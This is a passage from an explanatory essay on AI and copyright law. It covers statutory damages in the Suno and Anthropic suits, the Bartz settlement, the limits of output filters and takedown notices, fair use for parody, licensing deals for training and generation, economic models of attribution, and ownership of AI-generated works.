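| Publishers v. Anthropic, first lyrics suit | 499 | $374,250 | $15 million | $75 million |
| Labels v. Suno, first suit | 560 | $420,000 | $16.8 million | $84 million |
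| Labels v. Suno, second suit | 60,202 | $45 million | $1.8 billion | $9 billion |
| *Bartz* settlement | about 482,000 | $362 million | $14.5 billion | $72 billion |

The two suits against Suno show how much can depend on access to training data. In 2024, Universal and Sony labels named 560 recordings as examples because, they say, Suno would not disclose its training data. After seeing the data, they identified tens of thousands more. Judge Dennis Saylor refused to add these to the first case and suggested a separate one, which the labels filed in September 2026, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). The new suit is about copying recordings for training and ripping them from YouTube, and does not claim that Suno's generated songs infringe.

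Several things could reduce the $9 billion figure. If training was fair use, Suno would owe nothing for the copies it made for training, though the labels also accuse it of bypassing YouTube's copy protection, which is a separate violation. PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026) reports that Suno also pleads innocent infringement. That defence can lower the minimum to $200 a work, or about $12 million here, but Suno would have to show it had no reason to think it was infringing. Suno admits using a tool to download audio from YouTube but denies that this was unlawful.

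The statute also treats all the parts of a compilation as one work. The Second Circuit has therefore allowed only one award for an album, whatever the number of songs. The First Circuit, which covers Massachusetts, where the labels sued, considers whether each part has independent economic value. Labels sell and license most songs individually, so this test favours them. The question may not be settled soon, because Suno has asked Saylor to pause the second suit until he rules on fair use in the first. The parties' main motions in that case are due in June 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026).

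#### What the *Bartz* settlement paid for

The same multiplication helps explain why Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz*. Bloomberg reports that its potential liability exceeded $1 trillion. Seven million pirated files at the statutory maximum of $150,000 each would come to $1.05 trillion. That total was never realistic, because many files were duplicates or had no timely copyright registration. The settlement covers about 482,000 books, or roughly $3,000 a book before legal fees. That is about four times the statutory minimum and 2 per cent of the maximum.

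The $3,000 compensates for downloading and keeping pirated copies. It does not set a price for infringing outputs, since the authors alleged none and did not give up future claims over them. It also does not show what a court would award for training on purchased books, which Judge Alsup had held to be fair use.

Developers have reason to complain about damages on this scale. A company with a strong but uncertain defence may settle because losing would ruin it, and $750 can far exceed what an owner lost when a machine copied one song. Copyright owners answer that without such sums, developers would find it cheaper to copy first and pay the few people who sue. Both concerns are reasonable, and how much each matters depends on the defendant. The music publishers valued Anthropic at $380 billion in a March 2026 motion, so the *Bartz* settlement cost the company about 0.4 per cent of its value,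 while the same bill would bankrupt a start-up.

Winning damages for many works at once is harder in a suit over outputs than in one over training data. An owner can use a list of training files to prove that a developer copied 60,000 works, but an owner who sues over outputs has to produce an infringing text or picture for each work. In the second lyrics suit, Anthropic objected that a complaint about roughly 21,000 works did not contain "even a single example" of an infringing output. Owners of large catalogues therefore have a strong reason to sue over how a developer acquired and used its data, even if outputs worry them most.

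### Takedown notices, filters and injunctions

Copyright owners have dealt with mass copying online mainly by sending notices. Under section 512 of the Copyright Act, a site that hosts its users' files can avoid damages if it promptly removes a file after the owner reports it and meets certain other conditions. The user may object, and the site can then restore the file unless the owner sues.

The notice-and-takedown system fits AI generators badly. It protects companies that store material at a user's direction, but a generator creates the material. A notice also has to identify a particular file, which copyright owners can't do when the file is in a private chat they cannot see. If Midjourney deletes one picture of Pilchard, the next customer can generate another a second later. Notices are still useful when somebody offers the picture as a poster on a shopping site or uploads a generated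 copy of a novel to an online bookshop, because the owner can then find the copy and the site can see how the seller is using it.

To stop copies earlier, the company has to act before the user receives the output. It can block prompts that contain a protected name, which is simple, but descriptions that avoid the name can get through, as they did with DALL·E 3. It can also check the finished output, using software that compares text with an index of protected works and stops long exact matches, or compares pictures with reference images of known characters. YouTube's Content ID similarly uses reference files from copyright owners to find copies in uploaded videos. Such matching is good at finding the same recording or sentence again, but much less reliable at detecting a new picture of Snoopy or a retold plot.

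A court can order a company to use these tools, but the order has to be specific. In January 2025 Lee approved an agreement that required Anthropic to maintain guardrails against reproducing lyrics. Two months later she refused the music publishers' request for a preliminary injunction against using their lyrics for training. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) reports that she found the proposed order overbroad and unnecessary to prevent irreparable harm, and Music Business Worldwide adds that she thought money could make up for any harm. An order not to print the lyrics of 499 listed songs is easy to understand and test, but an order never to output anything substantially similar to any copyrighted work would give engineers little guidance beyond the Copyright Act itself.

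### Why most warnings would be wrong

Even a very accurate filter has trouble finding something rare. The imaginary service generates 10 million outputs a day, of which 1,000 infringe. Suppose a filter catches 99 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others.

- It catches 990 of the 1,000 infringing outputs and misses 10.
- It also flags 1 per cent of the 9,999,000 lawful outputs, which is 99,990.
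- It therefore raises 100,980 flags, and 990 of them, or about 1 per cent, are right.

Checking a single day's flags at one minute each would take about 1,680 hours, or 210 people working eight-hour shifts. If the company blocked every flagged output without checking, it would refuse about 100 lawful requests for each infringing one it stopped.

The result depends heavily on how common infringement is. If 1 per cent of outputs infringed, half the outputs the same filter flagged would be infringing. With only 1,000 infringing outputs, the company would have to cut false alarms from one in 100 lawful outputs to about one in 10,000 to reach the same proportion.

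A second filter that was equally accurate and made its mistakes independently would cut the flags to about 1,980, of which 980 would be right. Real filters tend to share mistakes, however, because two filters may well wrongly flag the same picture as Mario. A company could also check only the outputs of requests that seem to invite a protected work, where infringement is more common, but it would then miss accidental copies in the rest.

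Filters may still be useful despite these calculations. Refusing one lawful request in a hundred may be tolerable if the user can reword it and get a suitable answer. An exact-match filter for long passages should also have a false-alarm rate well below 1 per cent. The figures are a stronger objection to a broad filter for paraphrases, characters and plots, especially if a court treated each flag as evidence of infringement.

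### Filters cannot judge fair use

The calculation so far assumes that somebody knows which 1,000 outputs infringe. A filter measures resemblance, which is only part of what determines infringement. A cartoonist who mocks Pilchard's devotion to work and a seller who prints posters of him could request the same picture. After *Warhol*, the difference lies in how each uses the picture, usually after the filter has allowed or blocked it. The software could require users to state their purpose, but the seller could falsely claim to be making satire.

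This limitation affects parody most because a parody has to evoke its target. A good parody of Pilchard needs the helmet and the teapot, so a filter will score it high for resemblance but may pass a dull imitation with a different hat. Critics have the same problem when they quote a passage to discuss it. A filter has to make this judgment in a fraction of a second without legal briefs, and it can be hard even for people. In the lyrics case, Lee had full briefs from both sides and, Law360 reported, still could not get clear answers about the categories of output.

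Fair use does not oblige Midjourney to draw a parody. The cartoonist can still draw Pilchard by hand, but that option only helps people who can draw. If most people come to write and make pictures with a handful of AI tools that all refuse the same requests, the companies' caution would restrict criticism that copyright allows. The companies have good reason to be cautious, because they can owe $150,000 a work for letting an infringement through and owe nothing for blocking a parody.

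A company could reduce the problem by blocking only near-exact copies and leaving looser resemblances to be judged when someone publishes or sells the result. A court or a shopping site could then consider whether the work is a joke, what it sells for and who it is aimed at. But harmful copies would circulate for longer, and writers without a legal department would have to find them themselves.

### Individual creators

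A film studio can test a model with hundreds of prompts, keep the results for its lawyers and send the developer a list of characters to block. An illustrator with one webcomic probably does not know that a model can draw her hero, and she is less likely to get the character onto a developer's blocklist.

Registration rules also put an individual artist at a disadvantage. Copyright exists as soon as she fixes her drawing on paper or on a screen, but US law generally allows statutory damages and legal fees only if she registered the work before the infringement began or within three months of publication. Studios and record labels routinely register their works. An artist who didn't register in time must prove what she lost, which may be only $20 for one generated poster. The Copyright Claims Board, a small-claims tribunal within the Copyright Office, can award up to $30,000 per case at low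 cost, but the defendant may opt out, leaving her to sue in federal court.

Class actions can give individuals some of the leverage a studio has, as *Bartz* did in a case covering nearly half a million books. That case suited a class action because Anthropic had treated the books alike, downloading them and keeping them in one library. Claims over outputs are much less suited to class actions because what a model reproduces varies widely from work to work.

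Individual creators are users too, so they could be liable under Anthropic's theory that the user makes the copy. A freelance designer might ask for "a friendly bird postman", receive Pilchard without recognising him and put him on a bakery's van. Even if a court decides that the developer made the picture, she may have infringed by using it, because ignorance is no defence. Her ignorance could lower her statutory damages to $200, but only if she persuades the court that she had no reason to suspect infringement. The developer is much better placed to know that its model can draw Pilchard, and to prevent it.

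## What would licensing of AI-made derivatives involve?

A developer whose model can draw Pilchard could pay the studio for permission instead of blocking him, so that its customers could make pictures of him lawfully. Media companies began signing deals of this kind in late 2025, though much of what the press calls AI licensing covers something else.

A licence may cover training, display or generation. A training licence lets a developer copy works to adjust a model's weights. A display licence lets a chatbot fetch an article and show extracts or a summary in its answer. A generation licence lets users make new works that contain the owner's characters or music, or a performer's voice. Only a generation licence covers derivative works. A developer with only a training licence could train on all four Pilchard films and still infringe when its model drew Pilchard.

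Most news deals cover training, display or both. Sag notes that OpenAI's agreements with Axel Springer and News Corp pay for access to paywalled articles and for summaries in ChatGPT's answers. Reddit sold OpenAI and Google access to its users' posts, but it doesn't own the copyright in those posts and so couldn't have sued for infringement. *The New York Times* agreed in May 2025 to let Amazon train models on its articles and show short extracts in products such as Alexa. The prices in these deals are little help in estimating what a license for a sequel or a new song should cost.

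### The record companies' deals

Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and they announced a licensed service for 2026. Subscribers would be able to remix and generate music using the work of artists who chose to take part, but the results would have to stay on Udio's platform. Udio switched off downloads immediately. After users protested, it gave them 48 hours to download their songs.

Warner settled with Suno a month later on looser terms. Under the announced plan, people with free accounts could play and share their songs but not download them, and paying users would get a limited number of downloads each month. Warner said its artists and songwriters would control whether new AI-generated music used their names, likenesses, voices and compositions.

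The label needs the singer's consent for legal reasons as well as to maintain good relations. Copyright in a sound recording covers only the recorded sounds, and section 114 of the Copyright Act lets anyone make a new recording that imitates them. A singer's control over imitations of her voice comes mainly from state laws on the commercial use of a person's identity. The song she sings has a separate copyright, which often belongs to a music publisher. A service that wants to offer "this song in that singer's voice" may need permission from the label, the singer and the publisher.

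Suno released its v6 models on 9 September 2026. Bonifacic's *Suno trained its v6 AI music models* (2026) describes the release as the formal start of Suno's partnership with some big labels. ArtistDirect's *Suno Launches v6 AI Music Models with Licensed Catalogs* (2026) lists Warner, BMG and Believe as licensors. These licensors receive part of Suno's revenue and decide how much of it to pass on to artists. Suno had not disclosed the financial terms or which artists had consented.

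#### Are the new models clean?

Nine days later Universal and Sony, which have no licence with Suno, filed their second suit. They argue that Suno indirectly trained v6 on unlicensed music, according to Campbell (2026), in *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*. According to a Taiwanese report, 葉 (2026), in *唱片巨頭再告 Suno AI 侵權 批其新模型為「毒樹之果」*, Suno trained v6 partly on data from people's use of its older models, which the labels say it built by mass copying. The labels call v6 the "fruit of the poisonous tree" and say that training on an infringing model's output launders the infringement.

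A lot depends on what that data was. ArtistDirect describes it as users' preferences, while Begeek's *Suno pensait avoir blindé son IA musicale, Sony et UMG ripostent* (2026) reports that Suno said it used its users' creations. If Suno recorded only which of two songs a listener preferred, hardly anything of a label's recording could reach v6 that way. If it trained v6 on songs generated by the older models, the labels have a more serious complaint, but they still need to show more than that connection. An old Suno song that merely imitates the sound of a recording does not infringe the copyright in that recording, and neither does copying that song. The "poisonous tree" rule, which excludes evidence that police found through an unlawful search, belongs to criminal procedure and has no general equivalent in copyright. The argument may help the labels more with remedies, if a court first finds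 that Suno trained the older models unlawfully and then considers what Suno gained by it.

#### The musicians' suit

According to Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026), the American Federation of Musicians, a union, has sued the two labels. It alleges that they licensed its members' work for AI training without the members' consent and did not share the settlement money with them. The result will probably depend on the musicians' contracts, since a label that owns a recording can usually license it without the performers' consent. An artist's right to refuse an imitation of her voice also doesn't protect session players, because users are unlikely to name them in a prompt.

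### Disney and OpenAI

Disney made the clearest attempt to license derivatives. In December 2025 it agreed to a three-year licence that would let users of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, make short videos with more than 200 characters from Disney, Marvel, Pixar and *Star Wars*. The licence excluded actors' faces and voices. Disney also planned to show some of the videos on its streaming service and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, so the announcement gave no price for the use of a character.

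In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora, and both the licence and the investment fell through. Nobody learned what customers would pay to put Yoda in a video, or how often they would ask for something Disney disliked. But Disney, which is known for guarding its characters, had been willing to license them for AI-generated video. That may help it in its lawsuit against Midjourney, because it suggests that unlicensed pictures compete with something Disney might sell.

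### The circularity problem

Suppose the author of the lighthouse novel claims, under the fourth fair use factor, that a developer cost her a $500 licence fee by training on her book without asking. If the training was fair use, the developer didn't need a licence and she lost no fee. Her argument is circular because it counts the lost fee as evidence against fair use, when she was owed the fee only if the training wasn't fair use.

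Both California judges refused to count such fees. Judge Chhabria did so because he thought the claim was circular. Judge Alsup, in a passage that Copyhype quotes, accepted that a market for training licences could develop but said the Copyright Act does not entitle authors to exploit it. In *Ross*, Judge Bibas did count the threat to Thomson Reuters' data licensing, as Frankfurt Kurnit explains. On appeal, Thomson Reuters argued that Ross had proved the market existed by paying a third party after being refused a licence. Ross replied that nobody else had used headnotes to train AI, according to Sterne Kessler.

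Judge Stein has to work with two Second Circuit precedents on lost licensing fees. In 1994 the court found that Texaco's scientists had not made a transformative use of the journal articles they copied, and it counted the lost photocopying fees against the company because a clearing house already sold licences. In 2006 it refused to count lost fees for small pictures of concert posters in a history of the Grateful Dead, because the use was transformative and copyright owners cannot claim the market for such uses. If the choice of precedent depends on whether the use is transformative, Stein must settle that question, under the first fair use factor, before he knows whether the licensing evidence matters.

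The Copyright Alliance argues for looking at the market directly. Its brief cites deals between the major labels and the music start-up Klay, between Universal and the chipmaker NVIDIA, and between Getty Images and the search company Perplexity. Copyright Alliance's *AI Copyright Licensing* puts the market at $2.5 billion and projects $30 billion within a decade. Copyhype adds that courts exclude a market for parody licences because copyright owners seldom license their critics, a reason that does not apply to publishers who already sell training data.

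Copyhype is right about parody, but the deals are ambiguous evidence of the data's value. A developer that sees a 25 per cent chance of owing $2,000 for a book would rationally pay up to $500 for a release, even if the book added nothing to its model. If courts then treated such payments as proof of a market, each cautious developer would weaken the others' defence. In a brief to Stein, Sag argues that licences granting access or avoiding litigation do not establish a broader market. Hendrix notes that Stein's decision could shape the licensing market, so today's prices partly reflect guesses about how he will rule.

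The circularity problem mostly does not affect generation licences. Section 106 already gives the studio the right to authorise derivative works, so a seller of Pilchard posters cannot argue that it is circular to count the lost licence fee as market harm. The problem arises only if the user has a good fair use claim of her own, as the cartoonist who mocks Pilchard does.

### Could developers license everything?

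The Copyright Alliance's *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone* (2026) argues that licensing is already practical and gives developers better material than scraping does. It also argues that it is unfair for start-ups such as Bria and Moonvalley, which pay for their training data, to have to compete with much larger firms that do not.

Sag argues that clearing rights across the internet is "literally impossible". Training data is worth a great deal in total, but any one work adds almost nothing, so finding its owner and negotiating would cost more than the permission is worth. Large publishers can avoid this problem by licensing thousands of works at once, but they do not have enough text. Sag calculates that *The New York Times* would need about 316,000 years to produce the 15 trillion tokens on which Meta trained Llama 3.

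The two sides are partly talking about different works. *Market-Based Licensing for Publishers' Works Is Feasible* (2025) defends licensing for professional publishing, where the owners are known and many want to sell. Sag writes about forum posts, recipes and abandoned blogs. A court could find a working market for novels and none for the rest of the web, so a developer would need a license to use a publisher's novels but not to scrape a forum. The U.S. Copyright Office took roughly this position in 2025, treating lost licensing fees as harm where a licensing market exists or is likely to develop.

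Licensing derivatives also involves far fewer rights holders than licensing training data. A user who wants Pilchard, or a particular singer, normally asks by name, and a few thousand famous characters and performers probably account for most of those requests. The developer does not need a licence from every artist in the training data to offer these derivatives.

### Four ways to pay

| Method | Who sets the price | What it requires |
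|---|---|---|
| Direct deal | Developer and owner | An owner worth negotiating with |
| Collective licence | A society acting for its members | Members' permission and a rule for sharing the money |
| Compulsory licence or levy | A legislature or tribunal | A new statute, since owners cannot refuse |
| Royalty by attribution | Any of these | Evidence of which works contributed |

Direct deals are the most flexible, since the copyright owner can forbid downloads or certain scenes, but they leave out most creators. posth, a blogger with more than 20 years in content licensing, writes that developers have little money to offer for any individual work and that most creators have seen no concrete offer.

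Collective licences are meant to fill that gap. The Copyright Alliance cites the Copyright Clearance Center, which has handled photocopying fees since 1978, and the societies that collect fees for public performances of music. Sag objects that the music societies know what radio stations play, while nobody can reliably trace an ordinary AI output to particular training works. A collecting society for AI would have to divide its money by some crude rule.

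Suppose developers paid $1 billion a year and the society shared it in proportion to length across 15 trillion tokens. A 90,000-word novel is about 120,000 tokens, so its author would get $8. The writer of a 60-token forum post would get less than half a cent. ASCAP, the American society for songwriters, does not make direct deposits of less than $1. Restricting the scheme to professional books would raise the novelist's share considerably, but somebody would have to decide who counts as a professional.

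A compulsory licence removes the need to find and persuade each owner. US law already has one for songs. Once a songwriter has authorised a recording for release, anybody may record a cover version by paying a fixed rate of about 13 cents a copy. The performer may adapt the arrangement to her own style, but needs consent to change the basic melody or the fundamental character of the work. A similar rule for AI could allow training without consent and still let Pilchard's studio refuse permission for him to appear in a cigarette advertisement. In December 2025 an Indian government committee proposed roughly this kind of rule, under which developers could train on any lawfully accessed work in return for a share of their revenue.

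Deciding who receives the money from a levy is as important as deciding how to collect it. A study for the European Parliament (2025) argues that copyright exists to encourage future work, not to guarantee income from old work, and reports evidence that creators produce less after learning that developers train on their work. On that reasoning, the money should go mainly to people who are still writing and recording. Many authors would object that the developers copied their old books.

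Attribution would be the fairest basis for payment if it were reliable. It works tolerably for display, because a search system can identify which articles it fetched. ProRata, an AI search company, shares revenue with more than 500 publications in this way. Attribution should also work for a generation licence, since the user has named the character or the singer. It fails when millions of works each have a small influence on an output that resembles none of them, which is where artists would most like to have it.

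### An economic model of dependence

*Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, by the economists Annie Liang and Jay Lu, proposes a definition of infringement that would make attribution precise. An output would infringe a work if the model could not have generated it without that work in its training data. The paper offers this test, which is based on dependence rather than resemblance, as an addition to existing law.

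The model treats every work as a point in a space whose dimensions are features such as tempo or mood. A generator is a rule that takes a collection of works and gives everything a system could make from them. It has to satisfy three conditions:

1. It can reproduce every work in the collection.
2. Adding works never reduces what it can make.
3. Feeding its outputs back into it produces nothing further.

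The simplest example is a generator that can make any blend of existing works. Suppose five songs are placed at 0, 2, 5, 8 and 10 on a scale from purely acoustic (0) to purely electronic (10). The generator can make anything from 0 to 10. Without the song at 0, it could make nothing below 2, so every output between 0 and 2 depends on that song and infringes it. Likewise, every output between 8 and 10 infringes the song at 10. The generator could still make the outputs from 2 to 8 if any single song were removed, so they are permissible. They make up 60 per cent of what it can produce.

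According to the main theorem, the permissible share approaches 100 per cent as the collection grows. The theorem assumes that new works are drawn independently from one unchanging distribution, that the generator can blend any two things it can make, and that extreme works are very rare and not concentrated in particular directions. With enough similar songs, the generator can reach almost any point by several routes, so no single song is essential.

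If breakthroughs keep occurring, the permissible share need not approach 100 per cent. Suppose the most extreme song so far stands at 100 and a new one arrives at 150. Everything between them depends on the new song, so at most two thirds of the range is permissible. Liang and Lu suggest that this may happen in avant-garde art and literary fiction but may not in genre fiction and commercial films.

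This formalises Sag's point that one work adds almost nothing, and shows how owners gain by combining. If two songs stand at 10 and belong to different people, neither is essential. But if one label owns both, removing its catalogue leaves nothing above 8, so the label has a claim that neither musician had. Liang and Lu conclude that a group licence may be worth more than the separate licences combined.

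The definition is also relevant to the dispute over Suno's v6. If an infringing output enters the collection as a recognised work in its own right, the generator gains a second route to the same area and more outputs become permissible, which is the laundering the labels describe. Liang and Lu also allow the opposite treatment, in which an output of a later model still infringes if it depends on a work used to train the earlier one. The choice between the two treatments is a legal question, not a mathematical one.

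The test has serious problems as a rule for courts. It would allow an exact copy of the song at 5, since blending the neighbouring songs produces the same result, and it would give the artist at 0 a claim over music that resembles hers only in style. It also treats each output as either possible or impossible, whereas real models give each output a probability. Applying it directly would require retraining a model without each disputed work. Liang and Lu propose approximations, such as checking whether models trained without the work produce similar outputs. That would be a poor way to divide a billion dollars, but it could provide useful evidence in a dispute over one unusual artist.

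### Who owns a licensed derivative?

A user who pays for a Pilchard generator does not necessarily own the copyright in its pictures under US law. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register an image that listed his AI system as its author, and a federal appeals court held in March 2025 that an author must be human. The Supreme Court declined to hear his case in March 2026, which is not a ruling on the merits. Because Thaler had disclaimed any creative contribution of his own, the case leaves open how much a person has to do to qualify as an author. The Copyright Office says that prompts alone are generally not enough, but that a person can own what she visibly contributes, such as her own drawing or a creative arrangement of generated parts.

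Under Section 103 of the Copyright Act, copyright in a derivative work covers only what its author added. It does not extend to any part of the work that uses earlier material unlawfully.

Suppose a licensed user types "Pilchard in a snowstorm" and prints the result. The studio owns Pilchard, but nobody owns the snowstorm. If she paints the snowstorm by hand, she may own that, unless the licence assigns it to the studio. If she has no licence and no fair use defence, she loses protection for every part in which she used Pilchard. In *Anderson v. Stallone* (1989), a man sued because he thought the makers of *Rocky IV* had used his unsolicited story for the film. A federal court held that he had no copyright in any of the story, because the Rocky characters appeared throughout. But the Second Circuit held in 2015 that an unauthorised derivative can have its own copyright if it makes fair use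 of the original, so a cartoonist who draws a lawful parody keeps the rights in what she drew.

These rules help explain the limits on downloads. If no human wrote the new part of a generated song, the label may have no copyright it can use to stop strangers from copying that part. Udio can bind its subscribers by contract, but not someone who finds the file elsewhere. Keeping songs on the platform replaces some of the control that copyright would normally give and keeps them from competing with the label's own releases on streaming services.

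### Who gains?

The effect of licensing on small developers depends on what they are building. Liang and Lu summarise a model by the economist Joshua Gans, in which licensing improves welfare when a developer trains on an identifiable set of works. The effects of licensing are ambiguous for models trained on the whole web, where Gans would consider allowing the training and compensating owners who can show harm. A start-up making a tool for film scores could license a few catalogues, and would benefit if its larger rivals had to pay too. One building a general language model could not afford to license enough data. High minimum fees would also favour companies like Suno, which raised $400 million in 2026 while the labels were suing it.

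Owners of large catalogues do well under almost any system. They have enough material to make negotiating worthwhile, and their lawsuits give developers a reason to sign. They can also refuse to license, as Thomson Reuters refused Ross, and a refusal raises competition concerns when the owner sells a rival product.

How much an individual artist earns depends on the kind of licence. Her share of any training fee is likely to be tiny unless she belongs to a group that bargains well, and if she has signed her rights away, the label or publisher decides how much she gets. A generation licence could be worth more, because a platform can count each request for her character or voice and trace it to her. But that income would go mostly to people who are already famous enough for users to ask for them by name. An illustrator with an unknown webcomic character could list him on such a platform and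 earn nothing for a long time.
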